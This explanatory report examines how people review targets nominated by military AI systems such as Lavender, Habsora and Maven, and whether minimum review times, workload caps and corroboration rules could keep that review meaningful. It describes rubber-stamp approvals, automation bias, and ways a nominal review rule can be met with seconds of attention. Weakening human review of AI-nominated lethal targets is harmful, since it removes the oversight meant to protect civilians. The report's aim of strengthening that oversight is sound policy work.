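# Minimum Review Times, Workload Caps and Corroboration Rules for Human Reviewers of AI-Nominated Targets

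## How software nominates targets and people review them

In military targeting, an AI decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for the people who decide whether to attack. It searches satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and other intelligence for people, objects or places that might be targets. An analyst or officer, called the reviewer, accepts or rejects each machine-nominated target before it moves on towards the commander who can order a strike. Israel has used such systems in Gaza, Ukraine has used them in its war with Russia, and the United States has used them in its 2026 war with Iran.

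The software can nominate targets faster than people can examine them, and critics worry that review becomes a formality. Three limits might prevent this. A minimum review time would bar approval until a set time had passed. A workload cap would limit how many nominations one reviewer may decide in an hour or a shift. An independent corroboration rule would require evidence that the software did not use and that would not share its errors. Judging any of these limits requires knowing at what stage the reviewer acts and what information the reviewer can see at that stage.

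### From sensor data to a strike order

Armed forces keep much of this process secret and arrange it in different ways, but Israeli and American accounts together show most of the steps in a nomination. To find rocket launchers buried in fields in Gaza, the Israeli military trained an image-recognition algorithm to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide the digging, according to a December 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin for The Washington Post. The results of this and other algorithms feed a program named Habsora, or "the Gospel", which suggests locations to analysts. A former military leader told the newspaper that the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

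Lavender, another Israeli system, nominates people by scoring how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers raises the score. In the American Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir, a nomination can first appear as a yellow box around an object in live satellite or drone video. The system drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

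Israel's military, the IDF (2024), has published an outline of its review procedure, which it last updated in October 2026. An analyst must examine the basis and validity of a Habsora suggestion using the sources behind it and any other relevant sources. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's finding. In Maven, human analysts review and validate the labels the software puts on objects, a step that CSIS describes as quick and straightforward.

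Lawyers may join the review at this point or later. Five people told The Washington Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a proposed target before it officially entered Israel's target bank, a standing list of precise co-ordinates. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, also includes military lawyers in the targeting team, to advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire.

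Software also helps planners estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. One soldier described to The Washington Post how his unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that figure by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The formula missed people whose phones were off and children who had no phone.

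The commander weighs the expected military gain against the expected harm and decides whether to strike. In Maven, the same interface can rank the available weapons and aircraft by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can also order the strike and watch its effects there.

Several people therefore handle a nomination before a strike, but they do not all see the same evidence. An Israeli analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction. Senior commanders received reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew. Where staff work this way, the analyst may be the last person able to notice that the software misread a photograph or a phone record, in which case later approvals add little protection against that kind of mistake.

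### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How much time the reviewer has depends a good deal on how the target came up. Under the Air Force's definition, targeting is deliberate when there is enough time to include the target in a plan or in an air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the lead time of the air tasking cycle at 72 hours and proposed using AI to shorten it.

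Dynamic targeting handles targets that staff identify too late for the planned cycle, and planned targets that change. Deliberate targeting can cover vehicles as well as buildings, because planners can fit most mobile targets into the planned cycle, according to the Air Force manual. Some targets are also time-sensitive, meaning that they demand an immediate response, and even these may be planned ahead. The manual's example is a bridge that ground forces want destroyed at a chosen moment to trap an enemy column. If the column arrives early, the bridge becomes urgent even though planners have known about it for days. These definitions predate a revision of 1 May 2026, which changed 50 definitions and stressed that dynamic targeting is a process rather than a type of mission, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

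Dynamic targeting has six steps, according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a page from the military handbook publisher The Lightning Press. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. A sensor might first pick up a truck that may carry missiles ("find"). Staff then establish exactly where and what it is ("fix") and keep it in view ("track"). They choose a weapon and obtain the clearances ("target"), a crew attacks ("engage"), and someone examines the result ("assess").

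Much of the work of reviewing a machine-nominated target belongs to the fix step of dynamic targeting. Italy stated in a reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine, NATO (2016), that staff obtain positive identification in this step, confirming that the target is what they take it to be. Italy also held that only dynamic targeting leaves identification as late as the execution phase. Software is now accelerating these early steps. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that commanders still make the final call, but the process leading up to it moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

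### The duty to verify

The law requires a check in both kinds of targeting. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. It also requires them to choose weapons and methods with a view to sparing civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The words "plan or decide upon" plausibly cover the reviewer as well as the commander.

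Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross nevertheless holds that the duty to verify binds every state as customary law. The IDF's published outline also lists feasible precautions among the steps its procedures require.

Article 57 sets no minimum time for review. Many states read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, so what the duty requires depends on the situation. If a warehouse has been in the target bank for a month, a reviewer can feasibly request new imagery and a second opinion, and a one-minute glance would be hard to defend. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, the reviewer may have only one minute. A fixed minimum in seconds or minutes would give reviewers a definite rule, but they would still have to meet the Article 57 standard.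 A reviewer who waited the required time without using the means available would still have broken the law.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

An investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 made review time a public controversy in April 2024. In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects with little human oversight. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one unnamed source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person Lavender had marked was male. Fortune (2024), summarising the investigation, added that the list had at one point reached as many as 37,000 people and that Israeli intelligence knew the system to be only 90% accurate in identifying militants. Fortune could not verify the claims.

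If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male would have identified hardly any of them. According to Fortune, the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers. A male rescue worker whose phone records resemble a fighter's would pass that check whether it took 20 seconds or 20 minutes, so what the officer checked mattered at least as much as how long the check took.

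Many readers saw in the account a danger that psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which they act on its wrong advice, for example by approving a false nomination. They also cite research in which people made more errors of commission with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, so an accurate system can make reviewers less careful.

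A 20-second approval does not by itself prove automation bias. According to Abraham, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had made its choices or to examine the raw intelligence. Under those orders, an officer who distrusted the software completely could have approved a target just as quickly.

The Israeli military rejected the account in a reply that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. Both accounts may be accurate, because the military was describing what its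 directives required, while Abraham's sources were describing what people did in the first months of the war. Neither the reply nor the IDF's longer outline gives a time per target or a number of targets per analyst.

Dwoskin's later reporting for The Washington Post is more mixed. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli "target factory" around the clock, and many of its analysts had to vet nominations from the Gospel and Lavender. Vetting a nomination could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but that the number required fell to one at the outset of the war. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required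 was that the target was male.

Kahn and colleagues rely on this investigation when they call the early reports of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The investigation supports them only in part. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, and a review at the upper end of the range looks far from perfunctory. But the range covers analysts' vetting for two different programs, and the officer in +972 described the moment before authorising a bombing, which may have been a separate step. The reports of attacks with no corroboration, or after checking only the target's sex, fit Abraham's account fairly well.

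The 20 seconds are best read as one officer's description of a personal habit, since nobody has shown that they were an average. There is better support for the claim that some targets received almost no check, which two newsrooms reported, though both relied on anonymous sources. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the Royal United Services Institute in London, one of the institute's analysts pointed out that outsiders cannot fully assess such claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

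Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by Israel relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which reviewers could not correct by spending longer on the same information. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, was more favourable to the software. It argued that the tools could provide a useful start if the army employed enough analysts to further investigate each suggested location and each of the 37,000 people.

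### Counting nominations, approvals and strikes

Supporters of these systems reply that the old way of working left little time for judgement either. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The time saved on gathering data could go into checking each target more carefully or into handling more targets. Published figures on tempo give some evidence of which happened, but they measure different things.

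The most direct figure for a reviewer's pace comes from Bloomberg's reporting in 2024. A targeting officer in the 18th Airborne Corps estimated that one person could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The estimate counts approvals and doesn't show how much work colleagues had already done on each target.

A much larger number, 1,000 an hour, began as a goal. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for CSET, studied the corps's use of Maven. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quoted the report as saying that the "ultimate goal" was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Those decisions could presumably include refusals as well as approvals. Others have since given the number as a rate of output. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth,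 director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, reportedly told a conference in 2025 that the system was generating 1,000 recommendations an hour, and Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* said it could nominate up to that many.

Manson's figures for Maven are far lower. She told GZERO Media that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. A steady 1,000 an hour would be 24,000 a day. The hourly figure is believable as a peak or a goal, but it is a poor guide to how many targets reviewers face on an ordinary shift.

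The figures for Iran are counts of targets struck. In early March 2026, Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, recorded the US military's announcement that it had hit more than 2,000 targets in four days. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that the military had hit 1,000 of them within the first 24 hours; a school in the town of Minab was among the places hit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later wrote in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military hit 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, with more than 2,000 munitions. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. Airwars warns against treating targets, strikes and munitions as interchangeable, because one target can be struck several times and one strike can use several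 bombs.

After three weeks, the pace had slowed to 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

| Figure | What it counts | Average per hour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 an hour with Maven, 30 without | Approvals by one person | 80 and 30 | An officer's estimate, Bloomberg, 2024 |
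| 1,000 an hour | Decisions, as a goal; nominations in later accounts | 1,000 | Probasco for the goal |
| 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Targets processed, at an unstated stage | 42 and 208 | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | 42 | US military, March 2026, in Bloomberg |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck | 21 | US military, March 2026; Stanley's declaration, in Task & Purpose |
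| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | 14 | White House, April 2026, in Arms Control Association |

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, but that rate doesn't measure how long each review took, because many reviewers can work at once and staff may have developed a fixed site as a target weeks before the first aircraft took off. Strike totals also leave out the nominations that reviewers rejected, which took time too. Calculating minutes per target would require the number of reviewers on shift, the number of nominations they received and the dates of their decisions. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Of the American figures, only the 80 an hour describes one person's work, and it is a single officer's estimate from before the war.

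## What current and proposed rules require of reviewers

None of the main American or international texts on military AI, whether rules in force or proposals before Congress in 2026, contains a minimum review time, a workload cap or an independent corroboration rule. The closest to a time rule is a clause in one Senate bill that would allow, but not require, testers to check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement. Most of the texts use open-ended words such as "appropriate", which leave armed forces to decide how much review is enough.

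### The Pentagon directive and its limits

The Pentagon's main policy in this field, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The Pentagon published the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

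The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats defended that choice in a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, arguing that the right level of judgement differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The directive does require a weapon to finish its attacks within a timeframe that fits the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or seek further instructions. This rule limits how long a weapon may operate after someone releases it, but it does not give anyone a set period to examine the target beforehand.

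For reviewers, the directive's scope matters more than its wording. It governs weapon systems, and a program that gives an analyst a list of names or co-ordinates is not clearly a weapon system. The directive does cover target-finding software built into a missile, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes pointing out potential targets to operators. It probably wouldn't cover an American equivalent of Lavender, which would score people but not fire weapons. Maven is harder to classify, because the same interface that draws a yellow box around a truck also lets a user order a strike on it.

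### Three Senate bills

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in the U.S. Senate, would write the directive's phrase into law. It would bar the Pentagon from using lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The bill would apply the phrase to whether a commander may use a weapon, rather than to how engineers design it, as the directive does. The prohibition covers only autonomous weapons, so it would not help an analyst who reviews machine-nominated targets for piloted aircraft.

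Only the Secretary of Defense could waive the bill's prohibition, for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the weapon was no more likely to depart from the commander's intent than trained people doing equivalent work in equivalent conditions, judged by their documented error rate. To apply that test, the Pentagon would have to measure how often people get such decisions wrong. If it measured this for people working at different speeds, it would have much of the evidence needed to choose a minimum review time.

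In June, Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The bill covers decision-support software, listing "target recommendation for lethal operations" among the high-consequence uses of AI. Before the Pentagon deployed such software, a very senior official would have to find in writing that it had met a list of requirements, including realistic testing, legal review and a record of its known failure modes. AI could support analysis and make recommendations, but it "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions on the use of force.

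Each application would need an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them. These people would have to understand how the software fails, have enough information to see why it made a recommendation, and have the "practical ability" to pause or override it. The information requirement might help the Israeli commanders whose reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm. A lawyer could argue that an officer with 20 seconds per target has the authority to override the software but not the practical ability.

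That argument would face obstacles. The bill applies these requirements only "as appropriate to the application", and requires information to be provided only as far as technically feasible. A chain of decision-makers could perhaps satisfy the requirements collectively even if the first reviewer did not. An explanation of the software's output also would not be independent corroboration. If an analyst can see that Lavender gave a man a high score because he often changed phones, the analyst still has no second source.

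Only one of these bills, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, mentions a reviewer's time. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in June. Under section 6, testing "may include" checks on whether operators have "enough time to exercise judgment" and can reject or challenge recommendations, so a programme manager could skip the test of operators' time and still comply. The tests that "shall" take place, listed in the next subsection, cover whether the system works against an adapting enemy with civilians present, whether its AI is robust, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it.

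Even a conscientiously run test would not set a minimum review time for combat. If an exercise showed that operators needed two minutes to notice a mislabelled ambulance, a commander who later gave them 30 seconds would not breach section 6, because that section governs testing. The commander might breach other parts of the bill, which require procedures and training that make operators analyse the software's output, but those parts don't set a minimum time either.

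Schiff's bill also requires "independent review and analysis" by a designated commander before a system uses force against targets that nobody has previously authorised. This calls for an independent reviewer but not independent evidence, so the commander could look at the same photographs and phone records as the software and reach the same mistaken conclusion. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command over the weapon, who may be several steps away from the analyst who first saw the evidence.

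It is unclear how much decision-support software the bill would cover. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets, among other things, but exempts systems that are not weapons from its main duties. It also exempts a system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets without further human intervention or communication. This second exemption is puzzling because a nomination has little use until it reaches a person. A program that only produced lists of targets might be exempt on either ground.

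A further exemption lifts the main duties when a defensive system has too little time between detecting an incoming rocket and intercepting it for a person to authorise each shot. It applies only if death or serious injury to anyone is not reasonably foreseeable, so it would not cover a force that wanted to bomb an occupied building quickly.

### Section 1513 of the defence bill

The annual defence bill is a more promising route into law, because Congress passes one almost every year. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, would give the Pentagon one year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The revised policies would have to cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on employing force, including systems for developing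 targets. Pentagon policy would then cover software like Lavender, which nominates targets but does not fire weapons.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". In Clark's account, conventional planning had built-in checks and balances because it involved many people with different expertise. AI may consider the same factors, but people can hardly follow how it reached its answer. If Clark is right, replacing a planning staff with software also removes some checks that nobody had to write down, and the remaining reviewer has more errors to catch.

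Section 1513 would leave the Pentagon to decide what the reviewer must do. Officials would sort systems into categories by factors such as mission, human involvement and the consequences of use, then set requirements for each category. The requirements for approval and oversight would have to be "appropriate and operationally responsive", and those for operator intervention "realistic and combat-effective". This wording favours speed, but it would not stop the Pentagon from setting a minimum review time or requiring a second source for one category, such as software that nominates individual people.

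Section 1512 of the same text would require the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to measure how long the department takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update AI systems on its central platforms, and to report progress to Congress in each of four years. Section 1513 does not require anyone to measure how long people take to review what those systems produce.

| Text | Covers software that only recommends targets? | Rule on the reviewer's time | Waiver |
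|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | None | The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review of some weapons in urgent need |
| AI Guardrails Act | No | None | Secretary of Defense only, for up to a year, renewable |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Yes | None | None for this software, though Congress may receive notice up to 48 hours after deployment |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Doubtful | Testers may check whether operators have enough | None |
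| Section 1513 | Yes | None; the Pentagon would write the policy | None |

The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. The House also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending the package to the Senate. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

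Congress was still working on the bill in early December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering adding stricter export controls on AI chips. Section 1513 was therefore still a proposal, and its wording may have changed since May. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it in June, also lists a pilot programme on authenticating human approval of consequential actions.

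### International texts

The International Committee of the Red Cross has gone further than most governments in treating the speed of decisions as a problem. It recommends that armed forces make AI-assisted decisions at human rather than machine speed, slowly enough for people to exercise judgement. This advice covers decision-support software as well as weapons, but it does not bind states or set a review time per target or a maximum workload.

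Government experts have been negotiating in Geneva over lethal autonomous weapons, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Their May 2025 draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates. Like the limits in Directive 3000.09, these limits apply after a person activates the weapon. The text addresses weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so it would not regulate a strike that an analyst and a commander had each approved.

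Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's account called for keeping AI under human control. A treaty in Bessent's words would not set a minimum review time, because an officer who approves a bombing after 20 seconds is still involved in the decision.

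### Where "time for deliberation" comes from

The demand for thinking time goes back at least to May 2014, when governments held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars, told the meeting that human control requires, at a minimum, a commander or operator who is fully aware of the situation in the target area and takes an active part in the decision. That person must also have "sufficient time for deliberation on the nature of the target", on the need for the attack and on the harm it may do to others. There must also be a way to call off the attack quickly.

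Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who helped found the committee, based the demand for time on the psychology of reasoning. People make many judgements quickly and automatically. Automatic reasoning works well for routine tasks, but it tends to settle on the first plausible answer, suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. A reviewer shown a blurred lorry labelled "launcher" may take it for a launcher. Slower, deliberate reasoning can correct the mistake, but it takes time and attention, and distraction easily disrupts it.

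Sharkey distinguished five levels of human control over an attack:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

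Sharkey thought that choosing from a list of targets could be acceptable if the person had enough time and attention to deliberate about them, but worried that people would tend to take the top entry if the list was ranked. Because of automation bias, Sharkey considered it unacceptable for a person to approve a single target chosen by software, and a short veto period would make that bias worse.

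When a reviewer is asked to approve or reject one machine-nominated target at a time, the process looks more like the single approval that Sharkey rejected than the list. A minimum review time would therefore meet only one of the robot arms control committee's conditions, and Sharkey might well have considered the arrangement unsafe even with the extra time. Neither Sharkey nor the committee said how much time is "sufficient". The word is nearly as vague as "appropriate", but it is at least applied to time, and a reviewer can more easily complain of having too little time than of exercising an inappropriate level of judgement.

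### Open standards or numbers

The best argument for open standards such as "feasible" is that they don't set one minimum review time for targets that differ in urgency. A ten-minute minimum for all targets could delay a strike on a launcher about to fire on a town, and people there could die. A 30-second minimum would do almost nothing to protect people near a warehouse that has long been in the target bank.

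Numbers can also become out of date. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he was concerned that lawmakers might not loosen restrictions promptly as the software improved. That concern applies more to a number fixed in a statute than to the word "appropriate", whose meaning the Pentagon can adjust without returning to Congress. The same flexibility would let the Pentagon reduce review even if the software had not improved.

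Critics of open standards argue that nobody can breach an undefined standard. An officer cannot tell from Directive 3000.09 whether a 20-second review is appropriate, and neither can an investigator afterwards. If the commander also decides what is appropriate, any pace the commander chooses will meet the standard.

This reply is persuasive about the directive but too strong as a general claim. Courts regularly decide whether a driver or a surgeon took reasonable care without a statute that specifies a number of seconds, and they could apply Article 57 the same way. But open standards become more detailed only as courts decide cases, which requires evidence. Targeting files are usually secret and few strikes reach a court, so "feasible" has had less chance to gain a settled meaning than "reasonable" has in driving cases.

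The high volume of reviews is another reason to prefer numerical rules. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that precise rules take more work to write, because their content must be settled in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because people must work out the content each time. Precise rules are therefore better suited to situations that recur often in much the same form. If Manson's figure of 5,000 targets a day for Maven is right, reviews recur often, but it is less clear that the targets are similar enough. A single number might suit the hundredth artillery piece in an open field but be badly wrong for a house.

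Israeli practice shows that armed forces already use numbers in targeting, with mixed results. The 25% threshold for a green light in northern Gaza was clear, but it was based on a poor estimate. The number of pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to validate a Lavender prediction was halved when the pressure was greatest. But because the requirement was a number, people could later tell The Washington Post exactly how far it had fallen, which would have been much harder with a quiet reduction in "appropriate" judgement.

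A force could combine the two approaches, for example by setting a minimum time for nominations of people in deliberate targeting and allowing recorded exceptions for imminent threats, while still requiring reviewers to take all feasible precautions. The length of the minimum would matter a great deal, because a five-second minimum would have allowed every approval that took 20 seconds. Choosing a better figure requires evidence of how many errors reviewers miss at different speeds.

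## Minimum review time: what the rule would say

A force could adopt a ten-minute minimum review time and still approve targets after a 20-second look, depending on when the clock starts, what counts as review and whose time counts toward the total.

### The parts of the rule

The minimum review period could start when the software queues a nomination or when a reviewer opens the file. On a busy shift these moments may be an hour apart, so a period that starts in the queue can run out before anyone has looked at the target. The period could end when the reviewer approves the nomination, which would place all of it before that decision. If it ends when a pilot releases a bomb, the flight to the target counts towards the minimum, even if nobody reviews anything on the way.

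Elapsed time is time on the clock, whatever the reviewer is doing. Active time is the time the reviewer spends examining the nomination. A reviewer can satisfy an elapsed-time rule by waiting. With a ten-minute minimum, someone who opens 20 files together could approve them all ten minutes later, after spending an average of at most 30 seconds on each. An active-time rule would require at least 200 minutes for the same files. Active time is closer to what the rule is meant to ensure, but it is harder to measure because a computer can more easily record that a file was open than that someone was reading it.

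The rule must also specify whose time counts. Where an analyst examines a nomination and an officer then approves the finding, as in Israel, a ten-minute minimum could apply to each of them or to both together. There is a reasonable case for counting the whole chain. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, described soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and favoured moving critical tasks to earlier stages of targeting so that operators have fewer decisions to make under pressure. If analysts have spent two days establishing what a building is, the officer at the end may need less time. But the total should probably exclude time spent by people who cannot see the evidence.

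Drafters would have to choose which targets the rule covers and whether new information restarts the clock. If a truck drives from a field into a village, a reviewer who assessed a strike in the field knows little about the danger to villagers. The rule would normally apply only to approvals, so that reviewers could reject an obvious mistake at once. This would give a hurried reviewer a reason to reject doubtful nominations, which would protect civilians but might cause the force to miss some real targets.

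Someone will need the power to waive the minimum, if only for urgent targets. A shift supervisor who is responsible for the number of targets produced would be a poor choice. An officer outside the targeting team would be more independent, though slower to reach. Requiring a written reason and an expiry date for each waiver would make it harder to use one waiver for a whole campaign.

Finally, the rule has to specify what happens when the time runs out. The attack could wait until the reviewer approves it, or go ahead unless the reviewer objects. Noel Sharkey thought the second arrangement, a short veto period, would worsen automation bias.

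### Two rules called "ten minutes"

Suppose software nominates a house at 14:00:00. An analyst opens the nomination at 14:09:20, looks at it for 20 seconds and passes it to an officer, who also looks for 20 seconds. A shared-clock rule requires ten minutes to pass between the nomination and the final approval. A separate-clocks rule requires each reviewer to spend ten active minutes on the file, counted from when that reviewer opens it.

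| | Shared clock | Separate clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst may pass the file on | At any time | 14:19:20 |
| Officer may approve | 14:10:00 | 14:29:20 |
| Attention the house receives | 40 seconds | At least 20 minutes |

With separate clocks, the house gets at least 30 times as much attention. A spokesperson could truthfully describe either rule as a ten-minute minimum.

### The five-second proposal

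In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made this necessary, but they would have to notify Congress, much as the government already does for covert action and some cyber operations. The law would exclude defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

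ARI wants the window to make human approval the default, so that a force would have to justify removing the person. It also proposes a certification scheme that would require suppliers to document how an AI system fails and which uses it is unfit for before the Pentagon awards a contract.

The April paper discusses Maven and the war in Iran at length, but its five-second window would not obviously apply to them, because a strike that an analyst and a commander have both approved is not an autonomous engagement. A later article, ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, widens the proposal. It would require five seconds between a machine's "lethal recommendation" and the resulting engagement, which would cover a target that software recommended to a person. The article applies this default to non-time-critical decisions on people or platforms (vehicles, ships and aircraft)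 and excludes systems that intercept incoming rockets, mortar shells and anti-tank missiles.

Even the wider version would have little effect on most machine-nominated targets. The minimum applies to the time between recommendation and engagement, and the article does not require anyone to spend that time examining evidence. If Maven recommended a warehouse on Monday and aircraft bombed it on Tuesday, the delay would be many thousands of times the minimum, even if no reviewer had opened the file. The rule would matter mainly where software and weapon are so closely connected that an attack could follow a recommendation within seconds.

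Five seconds is also a quarter of the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on each Lavender target, a pace that critics treated as a rubber stamp. ARI places five seconds at the lower bound of the range in which human judgement is possible, and adds that operators also need training, a well-designed interface and commanders who expect them to question the software. In the later article it calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ARI would be content with five-second reviews, but a five-second minimum would not have changed anything for the officer, whose reviews already exceeded it.

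In ARI's own hypothetical example, a naval intelligence officer sees a software recommendation to attack a fast boat, with a confidence score of 94%. She has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the intercepted signal came from the boat in the picture or whether the software's training data included that class of hull. She could hardly answer either question in five seconds.

### Drivers, soldiers and the number five

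ARI bases the lower end of its range, five seconds, mainly on research about drivers who take back control from an automated car. In its reading, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a scene, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven.

The main study behind this is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). In it, 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic, seen from the driver's seat, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own. They got the number and positions of the cars more accurate with longer clips, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

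The study did not test five seconds, and its results between three and seven seconds give ARI only weak support. Over that interval, participants barely improved at counting the cars or placing them at the right distance, with effect sizes of 0.11 and 0.16, where 0.2 is usually considered small. Their grasp of the overall layout improved more. Lu and colleagues concluded that they could not make a general recommendation, because the time people need depends strongly on the complexity of the traffic. They also warned that their results might be too low, since the participants were alert and knew what the task would be.

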